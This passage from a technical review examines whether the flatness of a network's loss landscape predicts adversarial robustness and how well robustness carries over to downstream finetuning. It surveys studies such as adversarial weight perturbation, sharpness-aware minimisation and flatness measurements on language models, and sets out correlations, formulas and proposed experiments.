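Stutz and colleagues measured flatness numerically instead of relying on slices of the loss landscape. They trained a ResNet-18 for 150 epochs and first lowered the learning rate after epoch 60, when the network performed best. After that, its adversarial loss on test images rose, and its loss landscape became less flat by both average-case and worst-case measures.

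A single training run is weak evidence, though. In both experiments the overfitting began just after a cut in the learning rate, and many things change steadily from that point on, so the number of epochs completed would also correlate with the gap. Comparing separately trained networks is a better test.

### Flatness across training methods

Wu, Xia and Wang compared ordinary adversarial training with four improvements on it:

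- early stopping, which keeps the network from around its most robust pass
- TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against a penalty for predictions that change under attack
- MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones
- RST, which adds unlabelled images with labels guessed by another network

All four methods gave a flatter surface and a smaller gap than ordinary adversarial training, and the flatter the surface, the smaller the gap. But the early-stopped network had the flattest surface and was not the most robust. Its training stopped at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, roughly 20 points below where the full run ended. Wu, Xia and Wang concluded that flatness directly reduces the gap but improves test robustness only if robustness on the training images is also high.

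Stutz and colleagues measured flatness instead of judging it by eye, and did so for many more networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in training method, learning-rate schedule, batch size, activation function and regulariser. Average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with adversarial loss on test images. For worst-case flatness, the Pearson correlation was only 0.54. They suggest that worst-case flatness is harder to compare across methods because it is more sensitive to the size of the permitted weight change.

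These high correlations are with adversarial loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean higher robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues point out that when the loss is above about 2.3, reducing it mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers. For example, label smoothing, which trains on softened labels, improved the baseline's average-case flatness from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 37.2% to 38.8%.

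They also list the flatness and error of 19 selected methods, so flatness can be compared directly with robust accuracy and the gap. The table below gives Spearman correlations calculated from those published figures. A value of 1 would mean that flatter networks always had the smaller gap or the lower error.

| Flatness compared with | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and test error under attack | 0.87 | 0.64 |
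| Test error under attack at the end of training | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Test error under attack with early stopping | −0.09 | 0.13 |

Average-case flatness follows the gap more closely than it follows robustness, as Wu, Xia and Wang suggested. Average-case and worst-case flatness also rank these methods by final test error equally well, so the weaker result for worst-case flatness may depend on the networks and robustness measure used.

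The last row shows almost no relationship between the flatness of a method's fully trained network and the robustness the method reaches with early stopping. Entropy-SGD, the optimiser designed to find flat regions, produced the flattest final network by the average-case measure, but its early-stopped version was the second least robust of the 19. Averaging the weights over the course of training produced one of the sharper final networks, but its early-stopped version was the second most robust.

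This suggests that much of the correlation at the end of training comes from how badly each method overfits. The flatness values come from the final networks, so flatness could still predict robustness among early-stopped ones. That correlation would be more useful for choosing pretrained models, since few people would knowingly choose an overfitted network.

Stutz and colleagues measured some early-stopped networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. These were flatter and more robust than their own networks, most of which had trained to the end. That fits the general pattern, but the public models also had different, often larger architectures, so flatness may not explain why they were more robust.

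### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* and reached a more negative conclusion. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings: architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They checked how well various measures, including several kinds of flatness, predicted the robust generalisation gap.

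The rank correlation used here is Kendall's τ, which compares how two measurements order each pair of networks. It is 1 if they put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the measurements agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

The average-case measure from Stutz and colleagues had a τ of −0.42 with robust accuracy on test images. A higher value of the measure means a sharper surface, so the flatter network was more robust in about 71% of pairs. But the measure's τ with the gap was −0.36, so the flatter network also had the larger gap in about 68% of pairs, the opposite of what Wu, Xia and Wang found.

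This is probably partly because the collection includes networks with almost no robustness. A network that fails under attack on nearly every training and test image has a gap close to zero. If such networks are also sharp, they link sharpness to small gaps for reasons unrelated to good generalisation. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with an adversarial loss of at most 1.5 on the training images, the correlation with the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15.

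That still doesn't reproduce the positive relationship found by Wu, Xia and Wang. Another difference is that Kim and colleagues measured flatness on training images. An overfitted network can be very confident on those images, even under attack, and that confidence can make its loss surface look flat. But Stutz and colleagues also used training images to measure average-case flatness, and still found it a good indicator of adversarial loss on test images, so the choice of images can't be the whole explanation.

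Averages across so many networks can also hide the effect of changing a single setting, so Kim and colleagues calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over the groups. Among the more robust networks, the average τ between average-case sharpness and the gap ranged from −0.63, when only data augmentation varied, to 0.14, when only the optimiser varied. The standard deviations across groups ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. Flatness could therefore look like a good, useless or misleading predictor, depending on which networks were compared.

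Other flatness measures also did poorly, with one apparent exception. This measure is the reciprocal of the largest random weight change a network can undergo before its error rises by 10 percentage points, so a higher value means a sharper surface, though the paper describes it as flatter, apparently by mistake. With attacked images, its τ with the gap was 0.59. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the measure separating robust networks from non-robust ones. That makes sense, because if attacks already succeed on nearly every image, the error can't rise by another 10 points however much the weights change. Among the more robust networks, τ fell to 0.26.

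The adversarial loss on the training images predicted the gap much better than any measure of flatness did. Its τ was −0.78, meaning that networks with a lower loss usually had larger gaps. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar values of this loss, average-case flatness added little information about the gap, with a τ of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

The results for robust accuracy were more mixed. Kim and colleagues combined each measure with the adversarial training loss in a linear regression. The regression explained 12% of the variation in robust accuracy with average-case flatness and 48% with the measure based on a 10-point rise in error, which was the highest of any measure they tried. Some kinds of flatness may therefore help predict robust accuracy even if they predict the gap badly, though over half of the variation remained unexplained.

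Nearly all of these results rely on PGD with ten steps. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on every network would take at least a year on six graphics cards. They instead compared the two attacks on 30 public models, and the gaps under the two attacks were almost proportional for all but two models.

### Stronger adversarial training can sharpen the surface

Networks trained with different perturbation limits are also difficult to compare, because the limit itself may affect sharpness. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves that training a logistic regression model against larger perturbations produces a sharper loss surface.

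Their model is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. It gives an image *x* the score *w*·*x*, and the sign of the score decides the class. An attacker who can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε does the most damage by moving it directly against the weights, which gives the loss

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

Yamada and colleagues show that, at the optimal weights *w**, the Hessian is

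$$H=\frac{\varepsilon}{2\|w^*\|}\left(I-\frac{w^*w^{*\top}}{\|w^*\|^2}\right)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The curvature is zero along *w** and ε/(2‖*w**‖) in every perpendicular direction. If the weights have the same length, doubling ε doubles the curvature.

The curvature comes from the term ε‖*w*‖, which is the most the attacker can lower the correct score. For example, if *w* = (1, 0) and the second weight changes by 0.2, the length of *w* rises from 1 to about 1.02. By adjusting the direction of the attack to match the new *w*, the attacker can lower the score by about 0.02ε more than before.

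The theorem's assumptions are very restrictive. It requires the same weights to minimise the adversarial loss on every image separately, which happens only if

$$y\,x=\varepsilon\,\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}$$

for every image. All the images in a class would then have to be identical and lie exactly ε from the boundary between the classes. Two different values of ε would even require two different datasets. Still, the term ε‖*w*‖ adds curvature for any dataset, so the mechanism is more general than the proof.

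In experiments by Yamada and colleagues, ResNet-18s trained with larger adversarial perturbations had sharper loss surfaces and larger generalisation gaps. Random noise had much less effect than adversarial noise in the logistic model, both in theory and in experiments. In the theory, the curvature falls to zero if the loss on every noisy image reaches its minimum.

However, the theorem concerns each model's loss surface under the perturbation limit used to train it. A model trained with a larger limit therefore faces a stronger attack when its sharpness is measured. Someone choosing between pretrained models would attack all of them with the same limit, which could change the ordering.

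A stronger training attack can make a network both sharper and more robust to the same test attack. In the study by Stutz and colleagues, raising the training limit from 8/255 to 9/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 39.1%, while average-case flatness worsened from 1.21 to 1.33. The differences are small, and worst-case flatness improved from 6.48 to 5.84, so this comparison of two networks is only an illustration. Still, it is a reason to be careful about ranking pretrained models by flatness if they were trained with different limits.

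### Training for flatness directly

Correlations can't show whether flatness causes robustness, so it helps to make networks flatter on purpose. Wu, Xia and Wang designed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to do this. They add the worst-case rise in adversarial loss to the loss that training already minimises:

$$\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]=\rho(w+v)$$

Here *v* is a damaging change to the weights. The two copies of ρ(*w*) cancel, which leaves the adversarial loss of the perturbed network. Written out in full, the objective has one maximum over weight changes and another over image changes:

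$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

The constant γ limits the change in each layer *l* to a small fraction of that layer's length, usually 0.5% or 1%. Every image has its own attack, but all the images share the same weight change. For each batch, training works as follows:

1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD while the weights stay at *w*.
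2. Take one step in weight space that raises the average loss on the attacked images, within the limit set by γ. This step is *v*.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights *w* + *v*, using the same attacked images.
4. Remove *v* and update the original weights with that gradient.

With learning rate η and batch size *m*, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_{w+v}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

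Training therefore uses the damaging weight change only to compute a gradient, then discards it. This gradient favours weights whose surroundings also have a low adversarial loss. The procedure adds about 8% to the training time. Repeating steps 1 and 2 or using more steps to find *v* made little difference.

AWP improved robust accuracy on all three datasets that Wu, Xia and Wang tested. The table gives the percentage of test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under a PGD-20 attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

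| Dataset | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | End, without AWP | End, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy by 10.3 points at the end of training but by only 2.6 points at the best checkpoint. Most of the improvement at the end therefore came from preventing overfitting, which early stopping would also have done. The remaining 2.6 points are a gain over early stopping that weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation did not match.

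AWP also improved accuracy under AutoAttack. On a larger WideResNet, it raised accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. With RST, which already uses extra data, the improvement was only 0.52 points.

These results show that AWP works, but they don't show that it works by making the surface flatter. Two of Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments suggest that flatness isn't enough for robustness. When they raised γ to 2%, the surface became flatter and the gap smaller, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. They also tried random weight changes in place of adversarial ones. The random changes had to be about as large as the weights to make the surface as flat as AWP did with γ at 0.5%. At that size, the network was hard to train and its robust accuracy was lower.

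Wu, Xia and Wang think flatness helps as long as the network can still fit its training images. On this view, both experiments went past that point, which is consistent with the results. If they are right, we can't use flatness to rank networks by robustness unless we also know how well they fit the training data.

Other networks were as flat as the AWP network without being trained specifically for flatness. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, a network trained with a cyclic learning-rate schedule had the same average-case flatness as the AWP network (0.35) and was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack (46.4% versus 45.7%). Seven of the other 18 methods had better worst-case flatness than AWP, although AWP was the only one of the 19 to train against worst-case weight changes.

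Kim and colleagues used AWP as one of their two optimiser settings. If AWP reduced the gap mainly by improving average-case flatness, then when only the optimiser changed, the flatter network should nearly always have had the smaller gap. But among the more robust networks, the average τ in this comparison was 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.79.

### Flattening the clean loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is similar to AWP in that it looks for weights with a low loss in their surroundings, but it uses clean images instead of adversarial ones. If SAM improved robustness, that would be evidence that flatness of the clean loss matters too, although Stutz and colleagues say one can't expect such flatness to correlate with robustness.

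Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained with SAM were more robust than networks with standard training, without losing clean accuracy. They suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training in some situations because it takes less compute. They argue that SAM and adversarial training both train against perturbations, but of different strengths, and support this explanation with a proof in a simplified model.

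*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that SAM improves robustness over standard optimisers such as Adam. It tested this against attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 32/255, or about 0.125. That is a very small attack. An attack that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

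which is almost 14 times as long. The improvement from SAM is therefore not evidence that flattening the clean loss would protect a network at the limits used in most work on robustness transfer. Both papers also compare SAM with standard training, whereas the flatness proposal is about choosing between pretrained models that are already robust.

Work on individual images also suggests that flatness of the clean loss helps only against small attacks. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) studied how adversarial examples relate to relative flatness, the measure based on the head's weights and curvature. Walter and colleagues later derived the bound on the rise in loss under attack (ICLR 2026).

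If *t* is the largest rise in loss that one will tolerate, the bound guarantees protection for even a perfectly flat head only up to an attack length of

$$\delta=\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,t}{k\,m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *r* is the minimum length of the feature vector, *L* is the features' sensitivity to the image, *k* is the number of classes and *m* is the number of features. With ten classes, 512 features, *r* = *L* = 1 and *t* = 1, the limit is about 0.17 for images scaled to a length of at most 1. If *L* is 10 instead, the limit falls to 0.0017.

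Walter and colleagues observed similar behaviour in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. They used an attack so weak that the network still classified 90.33% of test images correctly, and recorded the loss at each of the attack's 25 steps. On many images the loss barely changed for several steps and then rose suddenly. The rise came later on images where the loss surface was flatter at the start. Flatness therefore tracked robustness to some extent, but the flat regions were too narrow to stop attacks from changing the label.

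Confidence probably explains part of this correlation. An image the network classifies with high confidence looks flat by this measure. It is also likely to lie further from the boundary between classes, so an attack needs more steps to reach that boundary. Showing that flatness adds information beyond confidence would require comparing images with similar confidence.

Walter and colleagues draw a related conclusion about whole networks. Measures based on the trace of the Hessian mix the stability of the encoder's features with the confidence of the final classifier, so a confident classifier can hide an encoder whose features are easy to disturb. They recommend assessing the encoder and classifier separately, which is especially relevant to SLF.

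## Do flatter pretrained models perform better on ordinary downstream tasks?

The 2019 paper by Liu, Long and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues cited for their proposal, concerned clean accuracy and mostly compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. Later studies are more relevant to the proposal because they compare pretrained or finetuned models with each other. None of them includes adversarial attacks, but if flatness can't predict ordinary accuracy, there is less reason to expect it to predict robustness.

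The most favourable result comes from small language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, the flatter ones did better on downstream tasks.

### Why the models should have the same pretraining loss

Models with a lower pretraining loss usually do better downstream, and the training that lowers the loss may also flatten the loss landscape. Flatness can then correlate with downstream accuracy without adding any information beyond the loss. For example, suppose the loss has a correlation of −0.8 with accuracy and 0.8 with sharpness, and sharpness is related to accuracy only through the loss. Sharpness and accuracy will then have a correlation of about −0.64. In that case, comparing the models' losses would be a better way to choose between them and would take much less compute.

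Liu and colleagues removed this problem by studying models that had nearly reached the lowest possible loss. The models were trained to predict a hidden word in a sentence. Several words may fit, so the loss can't reach zero. It is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, a condition they call the saturation regime.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so they generated text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate:

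- a random grammar with 200 words, which builds each sentence as a tree
- a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a word from each
- OPT, a published language model, using only its 2,000 most frequent tokens (words or pieces of words)

For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the downstream task was to recover hidden structure, such as which grammatical symbol covers a given part of the sentence. For the OPT text, the models were tested on two standard language tasks. All three sources could generate as much text as needed, so the models didn't overfit.

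Another advantage of saturation is that it removes differences in confidence, which distort many comparisons of flatness. At the lowest possible loss, all models give the same probabilities. Above that minimum, models with equal losses can still differ in confidence. Suppose one two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on every image, and another gives it 0.9 on half the images and 0.278 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.69, but if their features have the same length, the trace of the Hessian for the head's weights is about 1.7 times as large for the first model.

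### Measuring the trace without second derivatives

Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian of the pretraining loss, where a smaller trace means a flatter surface. They computed it before any finetuning, so it can be used to predict downstream performance.

At saturation, there is a shortcut for computing it. If *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of token *k*, then

$$\nabla^2 \log p_k = \frac{\nabla^2 p_k}{p_k} - (\nabla \log p_k)(\nabla \log p_k)^\top$$

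Now average over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The first term becomes the sum of ∇²*p*ₖ over all tokens, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since the loss is −log *p*ₖ, this leaves

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log p_k\|^2$$

To use the shortcut, one hides a word, samples a replacement from the model's predictions, computes the gradient of that word's log-probability, and squares the gradient's length. Liu and colleagues averaged the result over 10,000 sentences with 50 sampled words each. The shortcut relies on the model's probabilities matching those of the data, so away from saturation it only roughly indicates curvature.

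Like the largest eigenvalue, the trace changes when someone rescales a network's layers, and matching on loss doesn't solve this problem.

### Downstream accuracy at equal loss

One way to get models with equal pretraining loss but different flatness was to keep training after the loss had stopped improving. The trace kept falling, and downstream accuracy rose by 1.6% on the grammar data and 4.0% on the hidden Markov data.

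Liu and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for the falling trace. Some words remain unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the gradients from small batches never vanish. Under some smoothness assumptions and with a very small learning rate, this noise moves the weights slowly along the set of equally good solutions, towards flatter ones:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma\, \mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big]$$

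Here *B* is the batch size and ∇_Γ is the component of the gradient along that set. The theorem explains why longer training makes a model flatter, but not why flatter models should have more useful features. Anything else that improves steadily with training would correlate with accuracy just as well.

They also trained a model to perform badly on downstream tasks while keeping its pretraining loss low. During pretraining, they repeatedly fitted a linear head on some downstream examples and changed the encoder to raise that head's loss on other examples. They call this adversarial training, but it uses no adversarial examples. The table compares it with ordinary pretraining for a 235-million-parameter transformer on one of the grammar tasks.

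| Pretraining | Pretraining loss | Downstream accuracy (%) | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.20 | 55.7 | 8.01 |
| Designed to harm the downstream task | 3.20 | 50.2 | 19.34 |

Two models with the same architecture and loss can differ in how well they transfer, and here the flatter one did better. But the intervention targeted downstream accuracy and sharpened the loss surface only as a side effect. Testing whether flatness affects accuracy would require changing flatness and measuring whether accuracy changes too.

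The last comparison was between models of different sizes. On the grammar data, as the models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and the accuracy of a linear head on the frozen model rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Larger models give the head more features, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because randomly compressing the features to 512 numbers didn't affect the results.

### Making different sizes comparable

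The traces of a small and a large model are sums over different numbers of weights. To make the traces comparable, Liu and colleagues rewrote every small transformer as a large one that computes the same function. They widened the small model by copying its units and rescaling the weights, and deepened it by adding layers whose output weights are zero. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer that outputs zero changes nothing.

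The two-weight network *a*·relu(*bx*) shows how the copying works. With weights (1, 1), it returns any positive input unchanged, and its trace is 2 for an input of 1 and the squared loss used earlier. We can replace its single unit with two copies whose weights are all 1/√2. Each copy returns half the input, so their sum is still the input. Each of the four weights contributes ½ to the trace, so the trace is still 2. In real transformers, one component complicates this, and the trace stays the same only with respect to most of the weights.

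The choice of scaling affects the trace. Keeping both copies' first weights at 1 and halving their second weights would also preserve the function but raise the trace to 2.5. Even with a suitable scaling, the comparison can't separate the effect of flatness from that of size, because the larger models were both flatter and more accurate.

### Better features, but not necessarily robust ones

Several of these results come from linear probing, the clean-data equivalent of SLF. The encoder is frozen, so the displacement argument can't explain them. Liu and colleagues instead think flat solutions contain more useful features.

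They prove a version of this for an artificial language of brackets. Each sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must predict a hidden one. It can do this by counting the visible brackets, or by using many random neurons whose outputs largely cancel out. Cancellation makes a network sensitive to small changes in its weights. For example, if a network produces an output of 1 as 10 − 9, a 1% increase in the first term raises the output by 10%.

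The flattest solution has no such cancellation. A linear head trained on its features with *n* downstream examples learns to count brackets perfectly in new strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The proof covers a single-layer transformer with squared loss.

There is also evidence that good predictions don't guarantee good features. On another grammar task, a linear head reached 39.7% accuracy with the true word probabilities as its features and 49.2% with features from an ordinary transformer, even though the true probabilities have, by definition, the lowest possible pretraining loss.

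However, useful features can still be easy to attack, as Shafahi and colleagues found when they tested a non-robust encoder. A link between flatness and feature quality would therefore not show that flatness is linked to robustness.

Liu and colleagues call the correlation between flatness and downstream performance strong, but they describe trends without giving a coefficient. For the grammar and hidden Markov data, they drew the downstream sentences from the same distribution as the pretraining sentences. They left changes of distribution to future work, and finetuning a robust ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 involves such a change.

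### Pretrained models with different losses

Flatness can look like an excellent predictor when a study doesn't control for other differences between the models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured the trace of nine pretrained Qwen3 and Llama language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and compared it with the models' scores on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten.

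The rank correlation between the trace and the scores was −0.90, compared with −0.35 for the loss on the same examples. As expected, flatter models and models with lower loss tended to score higher. But the trace also had a correlation of −0.95 with model size. When O'Neill and colleagues adjusted for size, the correlation between the trace and the scores shrank to about −0.15. They also scored the models before finetuning, so even the −0.90 correlation was with abilities the models already had.

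Flatness did not improve transfer in a much smaller experiment. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, trained image networks on eight of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then added the other two. They varied network width, batch size and the use of dropout to get flatter and sharper minima. The flatter networks were no better on the new data and didn't learn the new digits faster, apart from an initial advantage on the digits they had already been trained on.

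The flatter networks did cope better with random corruption of the images. Kucharavy and colleagues think this is because flat networks detect the same pattern in several redundant ways, which protects them from noise without giving them more general features. Tolerance of random corruption isn't evidence of adversarial robustness, since most networks handle random noise far better than attacks.

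The experiment is a weak test of the flatness proposal because the networks differed in several settings at once and were not matched on loss. Kucharavy and colleagues also looked at whether minima become sharper during transfer. They saw some sharpening but called the results inconclusive.

### Flatness measured after finetuning

In their main experiment, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether flatness helps to choose a learning rate and batch size for finetuning. They finetuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with many combinations of the two, either updating all weights or using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then measured each model's loss, its trace and its score on the finetuning task.

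Models with lower loss tended to score higher in all four combinations of model and finetuning method, with rank correlations between loss and score from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace correlated more weakly with scores in each case, and for full finetuning of the Llama model the correlation was positive, so sharper models tended to score higher. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that flatness added no reliable information about scores beyond what loss provided.

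Among pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other, the flatter run scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The averages over whole groups had partly hidden this weak effect. Measurement noise may have hidden more of it, since each trace came from only 64 sampled gradients, while Liu and colleagues used 500,000.

Flatness tracked general ability better. Finetuning a language model on a narrow task often makes it worse at following other instructions. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with the IFEval benchmark. They finetuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on each of the four tasks with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. Across these eight checkpoints, the rank correlation with the IFEval score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for the loss.

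The negative sign means that flatter checkpoints kept more of their general ability. If all eight checkpoints were independent and flatness were unrelated to the score, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.71 would still occur about 6% of the time. But the checkpoints aren't independent, because they form four pairs, each trained on the same data. Muon gave the flatter model and the higher IFEval score in all four pairs, but if each pair were equally likely to favor either optimizer, all four would favor Muon one time in sixteen. Eight checkpoints are also far too few to establish that the trace predicts better than the loss.

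Smaller finetuning steps, rather than flatness, could explain the pattern. Muon worked best at a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, and the implementation scales Muon's steps to about the same size as AdamW's at equal learning rates. The Muon models may therefore have stayed closer to the pretrained weights, which would help them keep old abilities however flat the loss landscape was. Comparing how far each model moved from its pretrained weights would help separate these explanations.

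A larger set of runs, which varied the number of passes over the data, gave a much weaker correlation of −0.19 between the trace and IFEval at fixed loss. In the same runs, sharper models did better on the task they had trained for, with a correlation of 0.34.

The IFEval result is the more relevant of the two for robustness because robustness, like the ability IFEval tests, is something a model brings from pretraining and clean finetuning doesn't reward. But O'Neill and colleagues measured flatness after finetuning, on the new task's data, so they couldn't have used it to choose a pretrained model. By that point, they could also measure general ability directly.

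### Sharper models can do better on unfamiliar data

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a broader test of flatness that included both networks trained from scratch and two finetuned pretrained models. They finetuned CLIP, which matches images with text, on ImageNet, and BERT, a language model, on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They correlated sharpness with test error, so a positive correlation would suggest that flatter models perform better, whereas a negative one suggests this in the results that O'Neill and colleagues report.

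Across these settings, sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated more closely with training parameters such as the learning rate, and a higher learning rate can help or harm depending on the setup. In several cases, sharper models consistently tended to have lower error on out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from the training data.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, the correlation was close to zero or negative. These models shared an architecture but differed in data augmentation, weight decay and dropout-like methods. Rescaling is unlikely to explain the result, because Andriushchenko and colleagues used a relative measure of sharpness and tried it with and without normalised class scores. They also measured every model's sharpness on the same training images.

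They distinguish the strong claim that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation from the weak claim that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp models do too. The weak claim would be enough for someone who wants a safe choice from a collection of pretrained models, but it would not justify rejecting a sharp one.

These comparisons don't match models on loss, so they don't directly contradict the results from the saturation regime. But they make it unsafe to assume that flatness helps when the data changes, as the data does in most robustness transfer.

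### Repeating these designs with robust accuracy

The matched-loss design is the most useful to repeat because it measures flatness before finetuning. One could adversarially pretrain many encoders with the same architecture and perturbation limit, keep those with nearly the same adversarial loss on held-out images, measure their flatness, and test them with AutoAttack after SLF. Varying the strength of adversarial weight perturbation would change flatness more directly than anything Liu and colleagues did.

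The matching would be less exact for image classifiers, because nobody knows the lowest possible adversarial loss for CIFAR-10, and robust networks with the same loss can still differ in confidence. The shortcut for the trace would also fail, because an attack lowers the probability of the correct class and so breaks the match between predictions and labels. Average-case flatness would be a better measure.

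Continuing to train after convergence is harder to replicate, because robust overfitting makes the held-out loss rise instead of staying level. One could still compare two checkpoints with the same held-out loss, one from before the loss reached its minimum and one from after. The later checkpoint should usually be sharper, but it would also fit its training images much more closely, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of flatness.

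The digit experiment would be easy to adapt. One could adversarially pretrain a model on eight CIFAR-10 classes and then fit a new head on all ten. This would change the task but not the kind of images, so it wouldn't show what happens when both change.

Comparing optimisers would work well for full finetuning. One could finetune the same robust encoder on clean data with several optimisers, then compare flatness, distance moved and remaining robust accuracy. Under SLF, we would learn nothing about the encoder this way, because it would be identical in every run.

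Any of these tests would need more than eight models. With 25 models, a rank correlation must be about 0.4 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. SLF is fast, so nearly all the computation would go into pretraining the encoders and measuring their flatness.

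## Does flatness predict or preserve robustness through finetuning?

A direct test of the proposal would be to measure the flatness of many robustly pretrained encoders, finetune them all in the same way, and check whether the flatter ones are more robust on the new task. None of the studies below does this. The evidence consists of plots of loss surfaces, measurements on a handful of models, and experiments that deliberately flatten a model or use flatness to decide what to finetune.

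The loss-landscape plots are the weakest evidence. For pretrained encoders, the only plots so far are three slices by Fan and colleagues, who don't report a flatness value for them. A follow-up study could repeat the comparison of pretrained models in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* with robust encoders and measure the flatness of each one.

### Sharpness in four finetuned CLIP models

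Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, report sharpness alongside robustness, but they measured it after finetuning. They finetuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways and compared the sharpness of four of the resulting models:

- ordinary finetuning on clean images
- WiSE-FT, which averages the finetuned weights with the pretrained ones
- TeCoA, a form of adversarial training that ties image features to text
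- GRACE, their own method, which trains small added matrices on the frozen model, perturbs the weights in damaging directions, and penalises differences between the features of clean and attacked images

| Method | Uses adversarial images | Relative distance moved | Largest Hessian eigenvalue (×10⁴) | Similarity of clean and attacked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.38 | 3.5 | 0.48 |
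| WiSE-FT | No | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
| TeCoA | Yes | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| GRACE | Yes | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.85 |

(The paper's text gives eigenvalues ten times smaller than its table does, but the ratios are the same.)

GRACE reached 22.4% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, while WiSE-FT reached 0%. Chopra and colleagues take this as evidence that sharp minima make models vulnerable. But the two flatter models were also the only two trained on adversarial images, which would make them more robust whatever their curvature. The four methods also rank in the same order by similarity between clean and attacked features as they do by sharpness, so these data can't show whether feature similarity or sharpness matters.

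The comparison also provides little evidence on whether flatness preserves robustness, because CLIP's pretraining isn't adversarial. The robustness of TeCoA and GRACE comes from finetuning. Under AFF, too, robustness comes mostly from finetuning.

Chopra and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes bound that, unlike the one from Wu, Xia and Wang, has a term for how far finetuning moves the weights. Leaving out some further terms, it is

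$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2n\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H) + D$$

Here *R*_rob is the highest of the model's losses on clean, naturally shifted and attacked images, and *D* measures how much these three kinds of image differ. *H* is the average Hessian of *R*_rob, θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, *n* is the number of training images, and σ is the size of a random weight change.

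If one could choose the best σ and *H* did not depend on σ, the distance and curvature terms would add up to ‖θ − θ₀‖√(Tr(*H*)/*n*). Halving the distance would then reduce this sum as much as dividing the curvature by four. This matches the displacement argument, in which a flat model can lose its advantage by moving further.

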